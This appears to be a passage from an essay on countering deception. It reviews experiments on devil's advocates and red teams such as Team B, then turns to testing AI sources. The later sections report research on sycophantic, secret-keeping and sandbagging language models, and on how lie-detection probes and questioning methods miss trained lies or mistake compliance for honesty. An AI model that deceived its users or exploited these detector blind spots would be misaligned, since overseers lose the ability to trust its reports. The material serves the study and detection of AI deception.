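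Sternberg and colleagues also argue that a culture of criticism needs an institution for criticism, because people protect their own ideas and cannot see their own blind spots. The American managers of 1974 took nearly the opposite view. They thought a habit of challenge at every stage of the work was what mattered, and even supporters of a devil's advocate agreed that the habit mattered more than the office. Israel had the institution for five decades and its army still found a culture of pleasing superiors, so an office is clearly not enough. But nobody made the American managers show that their agencies had the habit, and those agencies had just failed in the way it was supposed to prevent.

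An obligation to reply would make the advocate harder to ignore. In September 2023 nobody had to answer the department's papers. A rule could have required Aman's chief to state in writing why he still believed that Hamas wanted quiet, and what evidence would change his mind. An honest answer to the second question might have included a detailed invasion plan and exercises to rehearse it, both of which Unit 8200 had already described.

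## Assigned critics and red teams: group experiments and real operations

Officials required to reply to an objection might just defend what they already believe. Psychologists have studied when groups defend their views and when they reconsider them. Most of their experiments compare an assigned critic, who objects because someone asked him to, with an authentic dissenter, who holds the minority view.

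### Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

An assigned critic seems to be better than none. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. In a dissertation based on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students, confirmed the review's other two main findings but not the one about conflict. He was equally favourable about ACH, which is a reason for some caution about his verdict on devil's advocacy.

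Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that role-played disagreement could have the same effect as real disagreement. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which she began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury claim by computer. They chose the compensation from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people would favour a low award, and everyone chose less than $150,000. The messages each participant read were in fact scripted. In some groups, all the messages agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for high compensation, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He used the same arguments in both cases.

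Participants then listed their thoughts about the claim. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate, who was meant to make them question their original position, instead thought of more reasons to support it.

In the second experiment, published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. Nemeth compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her own argument, and one known to believe it. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure.

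Nemeth's account gives no sample sizes, so the groups may have been too small to show a difference between the three advocates. Neither problem had a correct answer, so the experiments measured how people thought rather than whether they were right. But thinking of more possibilities is useful against deception, because ACH can't help analysts detect a feint until somebody has thought of it.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, measured what information groups looked for. They put 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different option. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their choice. The effect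 depended partly on confidence, presumably because people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to check it. There were only about 17 groups for each combination of these conditions, if the researchers divided them evenly.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reviewed their own research on groups of two to seven people. Groups favoured supporting information once they had made a preliminary decision. This bias was stronger when everyone agreed, and stronger still when they were committed and confident. A devil's advocate reduced it, though less than real disagreement did. This result is more encouraging than that of Nemeth's first experiment, perhaps because a live advocate can respond to the group, while Nemeth's critic had to follow a script.

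These comparisons are of limited use to an organisation that an enemy has fooled, because its head can appoint a devil's advocate but cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely. If everyone believes the lie, the only alternative to an assigned critic is to have no critic.

An assigned critic may also work better when someone already has doubts. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, and those that had mixed opinions and also used a devil's advocate escalated less. SOE's Dutch section escalated in a similar way by sending more agents when none came home. The experiment suggests that a devil's advocate might have achieved little in a unanimous section but more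 by taking up Marks's doubts.

### Why a role-played objection persuades less

One explanation is that assigned critics argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that they can struggle to defend views they do not hold, and so make superficial objections. This is probably a problem in intelligence offices, but it cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her critics all used the same words.

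Another explanation, which also doesn't account for the second experiment, is that sincere dissent is evidence. If a colleague has read the same files and honestly reached a different conclusion, the files may support that conclusion better than one had thought. An assigned objection doesn't provide that evidence. But in the second experiment, everyone knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was arguing, so they had as much reason to take her seriously as the authentic dissenter. She still had no more effect than the other advocates.

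Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to a role-player than to a sincere dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that one cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Nobody can persuade a role-player to change his mind, so people have little reason to engage with him. He also shows none of the courage of someone who sincerely opposes the group. If she is right, the label on General Graham's artificial dissents would have made them much less valuable.

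It would be better to find someone who already disagrees and make it safe for her to say so than to assign a critic. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* recommends training groups in ground rules that make dissent acceptable, because people think better about a disagreement when their group accepts dissent. The organisation does not need to know which dissenter is right, since Nemeth found that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong.

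Hiding a dissenter's identity may not protect her. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In some discussions, a language model regularly posted its own counterarguments. In others, it also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own. Juniors whose objections were relayed this way participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the model posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied.

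Lee and colleagues studied how participants felt and did not set out to test whether the groups made better decisions. A channel like this could have carried Vav's warning about Hamas to senior officers. But it would have hidden that someone who had studied the exercises closely believed an attack was coming, which was the best reason to listen.

Satisfaction can be a misleading measure of a critic. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a computer program. The program was right about 66% of defendants overall, but only 48% of Black defendants with few previous offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such people out of its training data. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old,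 played devil's advocate against either the group's majority or the program's advice.

Groups used the advice better when the chatbot challenged it and could reply to their arguments, but challenging the majority had no significant effect. People in the groups that could argue with the chatbot about the advice performed best, yet rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A critic may therefore help people even while making them less satisfied with their work.

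However, most of the improvement came on ordinary cases, not on those where the program's advice was no better than a coin toss. People facing a deceiver most need help when a normally reliable source is wrong. Still, the result is a reason to criticize the source of a belief as well as the people who hold it.

### Three kinds of red team

Members of a red team do work of their own instead of only objecting to someone else's, but the name covers several different jobs. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* treats red teaming as simulating the adversary, which armies have long done, and lists it separately from Team A/Team B analysis, which sets one view against its opposite. Other red teams look for weaknesses in their own side's plan. In the example where the defenders expect an attack at A, they would ask different questions:

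| Task | Question about the expected attack at A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Play the adversary | If I wanted to attack at B, what would I make the defenders believe? | Members may assume that the enemy thinks as they do |
| Re-analyse the evidence | What do the reports show to someone who has not yet formed a view? | The enemy may have planted the reports |
| Attack the plan | What happens to our defences if the attack comes at B? | The answer does not show how likely that is |

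Playing the adversary is the most direct way to think of a feint, because a player who wants to attack one place will soon see the value of drawing the defenders' attention to another. The exercise helps only if the people in charge accept the result, and the umpire of the Japanese war game before Midway did not accept it.

A new team that re-analyses the evidence is free of the impression that early reports made on the original analysts, but re-analysis doesn't protect it if the reports are lies. A team that looks for weaknesses in the plan doesn't have to detect the lie. It can show that an enemy attack at B would be disastrous and recommend a reserve that can reach both places. Following its advice uses resources whether or not the enemy is lying, so someone still has to judge whether the danger justifies using them.

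### Team B

A famous re-analysis of the evidence took place in the United States in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought that the official estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board proposed a "competitive analysis" in August 1975. Colby put it off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Two outside teams examined technical questions, and a third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet objectives.

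The team acknowledged in its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its members were experienced analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Their task was to decide whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. Richard Pipes, a professor, led the team, and its members included Daniel Graham, the general who had tried out devil's advocacy on Colby's staff in 1974. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, according to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), and Nitze later joined the advisory panel. The team had twelve weeks and worked from the data behind the official estimates.

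Its members were authentic dissenters, so in Nemeth's terms they had an advantage over a devil's advocate. But the organisers had chosen them for their opinion, which made it likely that they would find what they expected. The worked example of A and B shows how much this matters. Suppose that the five reports pointing to A come from one network the enemy may control, and that there has been one sighting near B. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2 × 1/3, or 2/3. Three groups of analysts who use Zlotnick's rule correctly would reach these conclusions:

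| Group | Starting odds on A | Odds after the evidence | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official analysts who expect A | 7 to 1 | 14 to 3 | 82% |
| Outsiders with no opinion | 1 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Outsiders chosen because they expect B | 1 to 7 | 2 to 21 | 9% |

The difference between 82% and 9% comes entirely from the starting odds. The outsiders had only brought a different assumption, though someone who read both conclusions might think they had found strong evidence of a feint. The outsiders would be right if the attack came at B, but they would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence before a real attack at A.

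Some of Team B's criticisms of the official analysts' methods were good. It accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as Americans would in their place. It also said they judged each weapons programme separately and so missed the combined effect.

But the team replaced these habits with a theory that was hard to contradict. It concluded that all the evidence pointed to an "undeviating" Soviet commitment to dominating the world. The team took risk-taking by Soviet leaders as a sign of ambition, and caution as a sign that they were waiting for the balance of power to improve and might be confusing their enemies in the meantime. Caution was therefore almost as likely under this theory as under the view that the leaders were simply cautious, so it could hardly count against the theory. CIA officers had treated Nosenko's information in much the same way. Team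 B's theory included deception, but the team had no independent channel to test for it.

The Senate committee thought it legitimate to ask outsiders for a review, but found that the team's composition had "predetermined" the result. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate opponents. The team had spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to the current one. The two technical teams did better, with give-and-take between the sides. Their questions were narrower and easier to settle with evidence than the question of what a government ultimately wants. Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate gloomier. He thought it had intimidated people with more balanced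 views.

Team B's effect on the official estimate is uncertain. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that the challenge had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Team B acknowledged that analysts had begun to take the Soviet build-up more seriously in official estimates over the previous two years, so some of the change would probably have happened anyway.

Team B's forecasts of Soviet forces did not hold up well. In the best-known example, it expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union deployed fewer than half that number. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates had also exaggerated how quickly Soviet strategic forces would modernise, so on that question Team B was pushing the estimates further in the wrong direction.

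Team B still has defenders. *Team B*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes one who admits that the team made mistakes but claims that Russian sources later proved it right on every key issue, including Soviet strategy for nuclear war. The introduction to excerpts from the team's report in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the team identified still harm American assessments. The team's defenders and critics may both be partly right, because it could have understood Soviet doctrine while overestimating Soviet forces. It deliberately gave more weight than the official analysts did to what Soviet leaders wrote and said, and it is easier to learn doctrine from such sources than to learn the number of bombers.

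The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977), a draft memorandum, raises the question of whether to revere Team B's report, discard it, or treat it as a useful but unsteady step in the right direction. The Senate committee's findings suggest that the third description fits the technical teams better than it fits Team B. A panel with mixed opinions might have made the same criticisms of method without committing itself to one conclusion. The committee recommended broadly representative panels for this reason.

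### The Red Cell, a Syrian reactor and the Abbottabad raid

The CIA created its Red Cell soon after the attacks of September 2001. Marchio's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) partly credits lessons from the failed American proposal of the 1970s. The Red Cell's staff write short papers that explore unlikely possibilities or look at events from a foreigner's point of view. The papers don't represent the agency's official judgment, so the writers can suggest that a shared belief is wrong without having to prove it. This also means nobody can score the papers as forecasts, and there is little public evidence of whether they have exposed a deception or changed a decision.

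More is known about two reviews of specific secret sites. In spring 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs that seemed to show a nuclear reactor inside a building in eastern Syria. American officials remembered their mistake about Iraqi weapons, so they had analysts who were new to the case look for other explanations. Participants later said the only serious alternative these analysts could suggest was that the building was a fake reactor.

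The possibility of a fake was worth considering because a planted reactor would have confirmed what many American officials already believed about Syria. But a government that builds a fake reactor to impress its enemies wants them to see it, and Syria had hidden the building's shape behind false walls and a false roof. The United States also had satellite photographs that did not come from Israel and showed the building before Syria disguised it. These photographs made it much harder to believe that anyone had staged the evidence.

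Syria was certainly using deception, but it was hiding something real, and the review strengthened the original judgment. American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because nobody had found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. President Bush decided against an American attack, and Israel bombed the site that September. The review avoided Team B's main fault because reviewers were asked for any explanation that fitted the evidence, rather than the best case for a particular one.

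CIA officials and outside reviewers disagreed about the same evidence before the raid on Abbottabad, in Pakistan. By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound there and suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in it. Nobody had a clear photograph of him. Shortly before the raid, a small group led from the National Counterterrorism Center examined the case and considered who else might be living in the compound. According to officials' later accounts, the most confident CIA analyst put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95%, the agency's deputy director at about 60%, and the most doubtful outside reviewer at 40%.

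The reviewers had no new source, so they mostly disagreed about how far to trust a circumstantial case. The deputy director was influenced by Iraq, where he thought the circumstantial evidence for weapons had been stronger. President Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden. If a raid was worth the risk at 40%, none of these estimates was a reason to cancel it, so the differences between them did not need to be settled. The differences would have mattered if the raid had been worth ordering only above 70%.

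### What the cases leave unknown

Bin Laden's presence does not show that 95% was a better estimate than 40%. If he had been somewhere else, people would praise the doubters for resisting overconfidence. Judging which group estimated better would require many similar cases. Suppose that in 20 operations the original analysts gave a probability of 90% and the reviewers gave 60%. The reviewers added needless doubt if the target was there in 18 of them, but corrected a serious error if it was there in only 12.

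Published cases can't be used to make such a count because governments choose which operations to reveal. They celebrate successful raids, but a red team that persuades a president not to attack a real target may leave no public record. A red team that approved a false belief is also easy to forget because it agreed with everyone else. Even in a well-documented case, nobody knows what the leader would have decided without the review.

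An agency could learn more from its own records if the original analysts and the red team each wrote down a probability before seeing the other's. It could also record the decision the leader was ready to make before he heard the red team. After several years, it could count how often the red team changed a decision and check whether the team's estimates were more accurate than the analysts', without revealing any operations.

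## Testing what an AI source says for inconsistency and hidden aims

An agency that keeps such records can learn how far to trust its analysts and its red team. An AI system that summarises reports or weighs explanations of them is harder to judge, because it may confirm a false belief even with no enemy involved. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to continue text, then learns from people's ratings of its answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can make the model sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with what its user seems to believe or want.

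A model may also mislead people in a way that serves some aim. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this deception if the system causes a false belief that leads someone to act to the system's advantage, whatever goes on inside the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a narrower category limited to systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. This excludes cases like the stick insect, which deceives predators without attempting to.

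### What changes when the source is a machine

Jones and Whaley expected a liar to make mistakes that an analyst could find. That expectation depends on four assumptions, some of which hold less well for an AI source than for a human agent:

| Assumption | Human agent | AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Lying consistently is costly | He must remember his story and fit new details to it | Costs little within one conversation, because the model has the whole text in front of it; costs more across separate conversations and long projects |
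| Some channels escape the liar's control | Photographs, intercepts, other agents | Original documents, and logs that other software keeps |
| The analyst knows what normal behaviour looks like | Seldom | Often, because developers can collect thousands of ordinary answers, but a new version may behave differently |
| The source has one lasting identity and motive | Usually | Doubtful, because a line of instructions can change the character a model plays |

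Some kinds of lie are harder to keep consistent than others. A model with no memory of earlier conversations will probably invent different details each time. But if it follows a simple rule, such as denying that it knows something, it can easily give the same false answer in a thousand conversations.

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks under a simulated supervisor, with random setbacks such as lost survey data. An auditor then read the whole record. Deception increased with pressure, and sometimes one misstatement led to the next. Tests of single answers would have missed these chains. The auditor's labels are judgments. Still, SOE's Dutch section could have used a similar auditor to read all the excuses together.

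An analyst who knows what is normal for one model still has no general list of the signs of lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge 700 true and false statements made by people. The models were right 54.6% of the time on their own and 54.5% of the time when they could consult texts on seven theories of deception. People do about as well. A model's lies may differ from human ones, but the result gives no reason to expect that wording alone will reveal them.

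The assumption that a source's identity stays the same causes the most trouble with an AI. Nosenko's interrogators could assume that they would face the same man, with the same loyalties, the next morning. But when Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to get the model to stop saying so. They think the instruction may have changed what the model took to be true, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

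Analysts can also test an AI source in ways they never could test a human agent. Nosenko remembered each interrogation, so every question affected his later answers. But analysts can ask a model a question, then start again from the same point and ask it with one word changed. They can also mix in hundreds of questions whose answers they already know. If they have access to the model itself, not only its replies, they can record the numbers it computes internally as it answers.

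### Five hypotheses and a reversal test

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack good information, it may be agreeing with what the user seems to think, or it may have an aim that the user's false belief would serve. The words are identical in all three cases. An analyst who applies ACH should add that the model may be right, and that someone else may have fed it false data. That makes five hypotheses, and different tests bear on different ones:

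| Test | Accurate | Mistaken | Sycophantic | Strategically deceptive | Fed false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the user's stated belief | Same answer | Same answer | Often changes | Same answer, if the lie is fixed | Same answer |
| Change what the model could gain | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | May change | Same answer |
| Supply documents from another origin | Same answer | May change | Same answer | Same answer | Changes |

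Suppose that an analyst gives a model the reports on a possible attack, says that he expects it at A, and receives the answer A. In a fresh conversation he supplies the same reports but says that he expects B. An accurate model keeps its answer 90% of the time, a sycophantic one 30% and a strategic deceiver 90%. Assume 90% for the other two hypotheses as well, and some starting probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Before the test | If the model keeps its answer | If it changes its answer |
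|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 58% | 23% |
| Mistaken | 15% | 17% | 7% |
| Sycophantic | 20% | 8% | 64% |
| Strategically deceptive | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Fed false data | 10% | 12% | 5% |

The test is good at detecting flattery. If a model keeps its answer in three independent reversals, the odds that it is accurate rather than sycophantic rise by a factor of 27. But the odds that it is accurate rather than strategically deceptive stay at 10 to 1 however many reversals are run, because both kinds of model behave the same way in the test. An analyst who thought the test had checked the model's honesty would be worse off than before running it.

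A changed answer also needs careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could choose to flatter because agreement wins good ratings, which they call strategic sycophancy. Such a model would fail the reversal test just as any other sycophantic model would, so the test can detect flattery but can't show whether it is strategic. The analyst should also ask the question a few times without stating any belief, since a model's wording, and sometimes its conclusion, can vary by chance.

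To check whether an AI's answers are strategic, a tester has to vary something that matters to the suspected aim. Shi and colleagues list four ways researchers do this or otherwise look for a goal: they change the incentive to deceive, read the model's reasoning, compare its promises with its later actions, or examine its internal states. All four require some idea of what the model's goal might be, just as the CIA's reviewers needed some idea of what the KGB would sacrifice for Nosenko.

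These tests will not reveal that someone has fed the model false data. If the enemy planted five reports that point to A, an honest and competent model will summarise them faithfully, give the same summary every time, and show no internal sign of lying. The summary may also make it harder to find out who wrote the reports, by merging five from one network into one confidently worded paragraph.

### How sycophancy affects users' confidence

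Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how a sycophantic model can mislead a perfectly rational user with only true examples, if it chooses them to fit what the user already thinks.

Suppose a chatbot user has to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. He sees 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the rule is "even numbers". Among the numbers up to 20, eight sets fit his guess and 1,000 fit the true rule. If he then receives 8-10-12 and assumes it was drawn at random from the sets that fit the rule, it is 125 times likelier under his guess than under the true rule. Two such examples multiply the odds he gives his guess over the true rule by more than 15,000. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched his guess, he would have seen it under either rule, so the likelihood ratio L is 1 and he has learned nothing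 about which rule is right.

Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about many such users. Let *d₀* be the evidence they start with and *d₁* an example that the chatbot draws from whatever hypothesis each user states. If users state each hypothesis *h* as often as they find it probable, then

average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The group therefore gets no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more certain of his own guess because he keeps receiving examples that fit it.

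They tested this on 557 people, who stated a guess and their confidence in it over three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The true rule was "even numbers". Some participants used the chatbot with no instructions on how to choose examples, and others used versions that chose them in a set way:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
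| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as one instructed to confirm every guess. When the chatbot was instructed to praise people enthusiastically, 11.8% of them found the rule, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone. People who saw random examples became much less confident, and this was mostly justified, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule. The typical participant spent only five minutes on the task and had nothing at stake, so the effects may be larger or smaller in professional work.

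The result is closely relevant to expectation-confirming deception, because a double agent who reports only the true facts that fit what the enemy already expects does the same thing as this chatbot. An analyst who asks a model for "evidence that the attack is coming at A" is in effect asking it to leave out true reports that point elsewhere.

Models often defer to users on matters of fact as well. Batista and Griffiths cite two studies from 2025. Fanous and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, and in 14.7% the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues stated wrong opinions to seven families of models, which agreed 63.7% of the time on average. The rates for individual families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. An agency should therefore measure the rate for the model it uses rather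 than rely on an average, particularly as developers have since replaced most of the models in those studies.

Users are poorly placed to notice when an AI is flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people had more trust in both the competence and the integrity of a sycophantic model, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. An agency that picks its AI tools by asking analysts which ones they find helpful may therefore favor tools that flatter them.

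The effect on confidence is less certain. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday questions with versions of a chatbot that differed in how sycophantic they were. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions, although they changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. They rated the objective version as less respectful than the others. Talking a question over may raise confidence whatever the chatbot says. The rule-finding task was also better suited to showing an effect, because each example either fitted the user's guess or refuted it, while an objective chatbot may not offer such decisive evidence in an everyday discussion.

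The simplest protection is for the analyst to keep his opinion out of the question. This is harder than it sounds, because a model can infer his opinion from earlier messages, from the documents he attaches, or from a request to check whether a conclusion "holds up". A colleague who does not know the favoured hypothesis could write the question for him.

### Repeated and planted questions

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) proposes using inconsistency to distinguish a mistaken model from a deceptive one. A mistaken model gives the same wrong answer however the question is asked, while a deceptive model answers correctly in one setting and falsely in another where the falsehood serves it. In one example, the model answers "Intel" to a plain question but "AMD" to a related question that contains a cue toward AMD. Comparing the two answers requires no access to the model's reasoning or internal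 states.

An answer that changes with a cue is good evidence against simple error, but sycophantic models also change their answers this way, so an analyst needs to try different kinds of cues to tell flattery from a hidden aim. If the answer follows the user's opinion, whatever that opinion is, flattery is the better explanation. If it shifts only in favour of one company, or only when someone is deciding what to buy, a hidden aim becomes more likely.

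Smith and colleagues note that questioning is often enough to establish what a model takes to be true, provided that its answers agree across different wordings, but that it may fail when the model is keeping up a lie. A model that always tells the same lie gives consistent answers, so the analyst has to ask about something else that depends on the same hidden fact.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this method on models they had trained to keep secrets. One model acted as though its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*, revealing the hidden belief. Across held-out questions of this kind, the hidden belief appeared in 60% of answers from models built on one version of Qwen and 78% from models built on a newer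 one. The method resembles the American message about Midway's water supply, in that the question seems harmless but the answer reveals the secret.

Cooney and colleagues also asked control questions to which the model could truthfully answer no, such as whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. Without these, a detector that treated every denial as a lie would have looked perfect. Another of their models deliberately did badly at mathematics in English but performed normally in other languages, so comparing its results across languages would expose it.

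Planted questions with known answers let an analyst estimate how often a model lies on a particular kind of question. If it lies on a share *q* of them, *n* independent questions will catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 100 planted questions, the chance of catching at least one lie is 99% if the model lies 5% of the time and 63% if it lies 1% of the time. The test can miss a deceiver that saves its lie for one decision that matters. The planted questions must also look real. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro sets of instructions and asked who had probably written them. It very often named AI researchers when the instructions came from a well-known honesty test, but seldom when they came from ordinary businesses.

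To test whether a model has lied, researchers using a method from 2023 ask it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspicious answer and train a classifier on how strongly it leans towards yes or no on each. On models that Cooney and colleagues had only instructed to lie, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. On models they had trained to lie, it fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

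### Classifiers that read internal states

As a language model produces each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations from honest and dishonest answers, then use it to score new answers. The model does not write its activations for anyone to read, so they look like the independent channel that analysts have long wanted.

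Some early results were encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments, with over 90% accuracy in some models that reason before answering. Accuracy was 70–80% in ordinary models of a similar size and no better than chance in the smallest models. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns that carried information about deception, depending on the model, so one probe may detect only a small part of that information.

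Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold. When they corrected the error, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Their own tests cover 31 models for lies on instruction, and 13 that they trained to lie. Two of their four detectors were probes. One followed the 2025 design, and the other read the activations at the moment when the model answered "did you lie?":

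| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Detection of lies told on instruction improved as models became more capable, but nobody knows whether the same is true of lies that models are trained to tell. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 85% when Cooney and colleagues only instructed a model to keep the secret about gender, so the training probably caused the probe's decline. The other two detectors did poorly on that secret even without training, which suggests that they had learned to recognise something other than lying. Asking a follow-up question doesn't always help either. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that adding "Did you respond truthfully?"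 before using a probe greatly improved detection for Meta's Llama on one set of questions, made no difference on another, and made it somewhat worse for Qwen.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what eight earlier probes detect. They asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and supplied either a correct answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", or a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". On Llama, seven of the eight probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more honest. The eighth got this test right but ranked answers backwards on others. The probes had learned mainly from examples in which the honest answer was also the expected one, so they had partly learned to detect compliance.

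This is a serious fault in a defence against confirming lies. A sycophantic answer gives the user what he wants, so a probe that scores compliance as honesty may pass the answers that most need checking. Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. They tested it on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They put true and false answers after the same instructions, so the probe could not use the instructions to tell them apart. The new probe ranked a true answer as more honest than a false one about 98% of the time. An earlier "did you lie?" probe did so 33% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The new probe's perfect scores on the tests of compliance and similar faults are less impressive, because its designers chose the training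 examples to remove those faults. They expect to find others.

A probe can also respond to a model's wording rather than its dishonesty. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. Nearly all the lies were denials, so a rule that flagged every "I don't know" would do very well without detecting any dishonesty. The study therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all used exactly the same sentence. Most of the probes could not tell the lies from the honest answers. Only one could, and it compared the model's internal state on questions it could answer with its state on questions nobody could answer. That probe worked on two of four models, worked narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth.

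None of the six detectors compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers. How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how common lies are. At a 47% detection rate, if 5% of answers are lies, about 71% of alarms will be real. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, 100,000 answers will produce 47 real alarms and 999 false ones. In either case more than half the lies will pass, so the absence of an alarm is little reason to trust an answer that an analyst already doubted.

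Looking for a part of the model that someone has labelled "deception" has worked less well. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game that rewarded players for lying about their side, and every model lied at least once. In the models whose internal features could be inspected, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" rarely became active during these lies, and reducing their activity did not stop the lying. In a separate test on insider trading, the pattern across all the features, whatever their labels, distinguished a Llama model's answers when it made a forbidden trade from its answers when it refused. But the most useful features concerned trading and securities regulation, so they may have shown only that a trade was under way. Some models played as few as two games, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

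### Whether written reasoning is an independent channel

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Cooney and colleagues had another model judge this reasoning, the judge detected trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 82%, far better than any probe. Part of that lead arose because they had kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning revealed what it was hiding.

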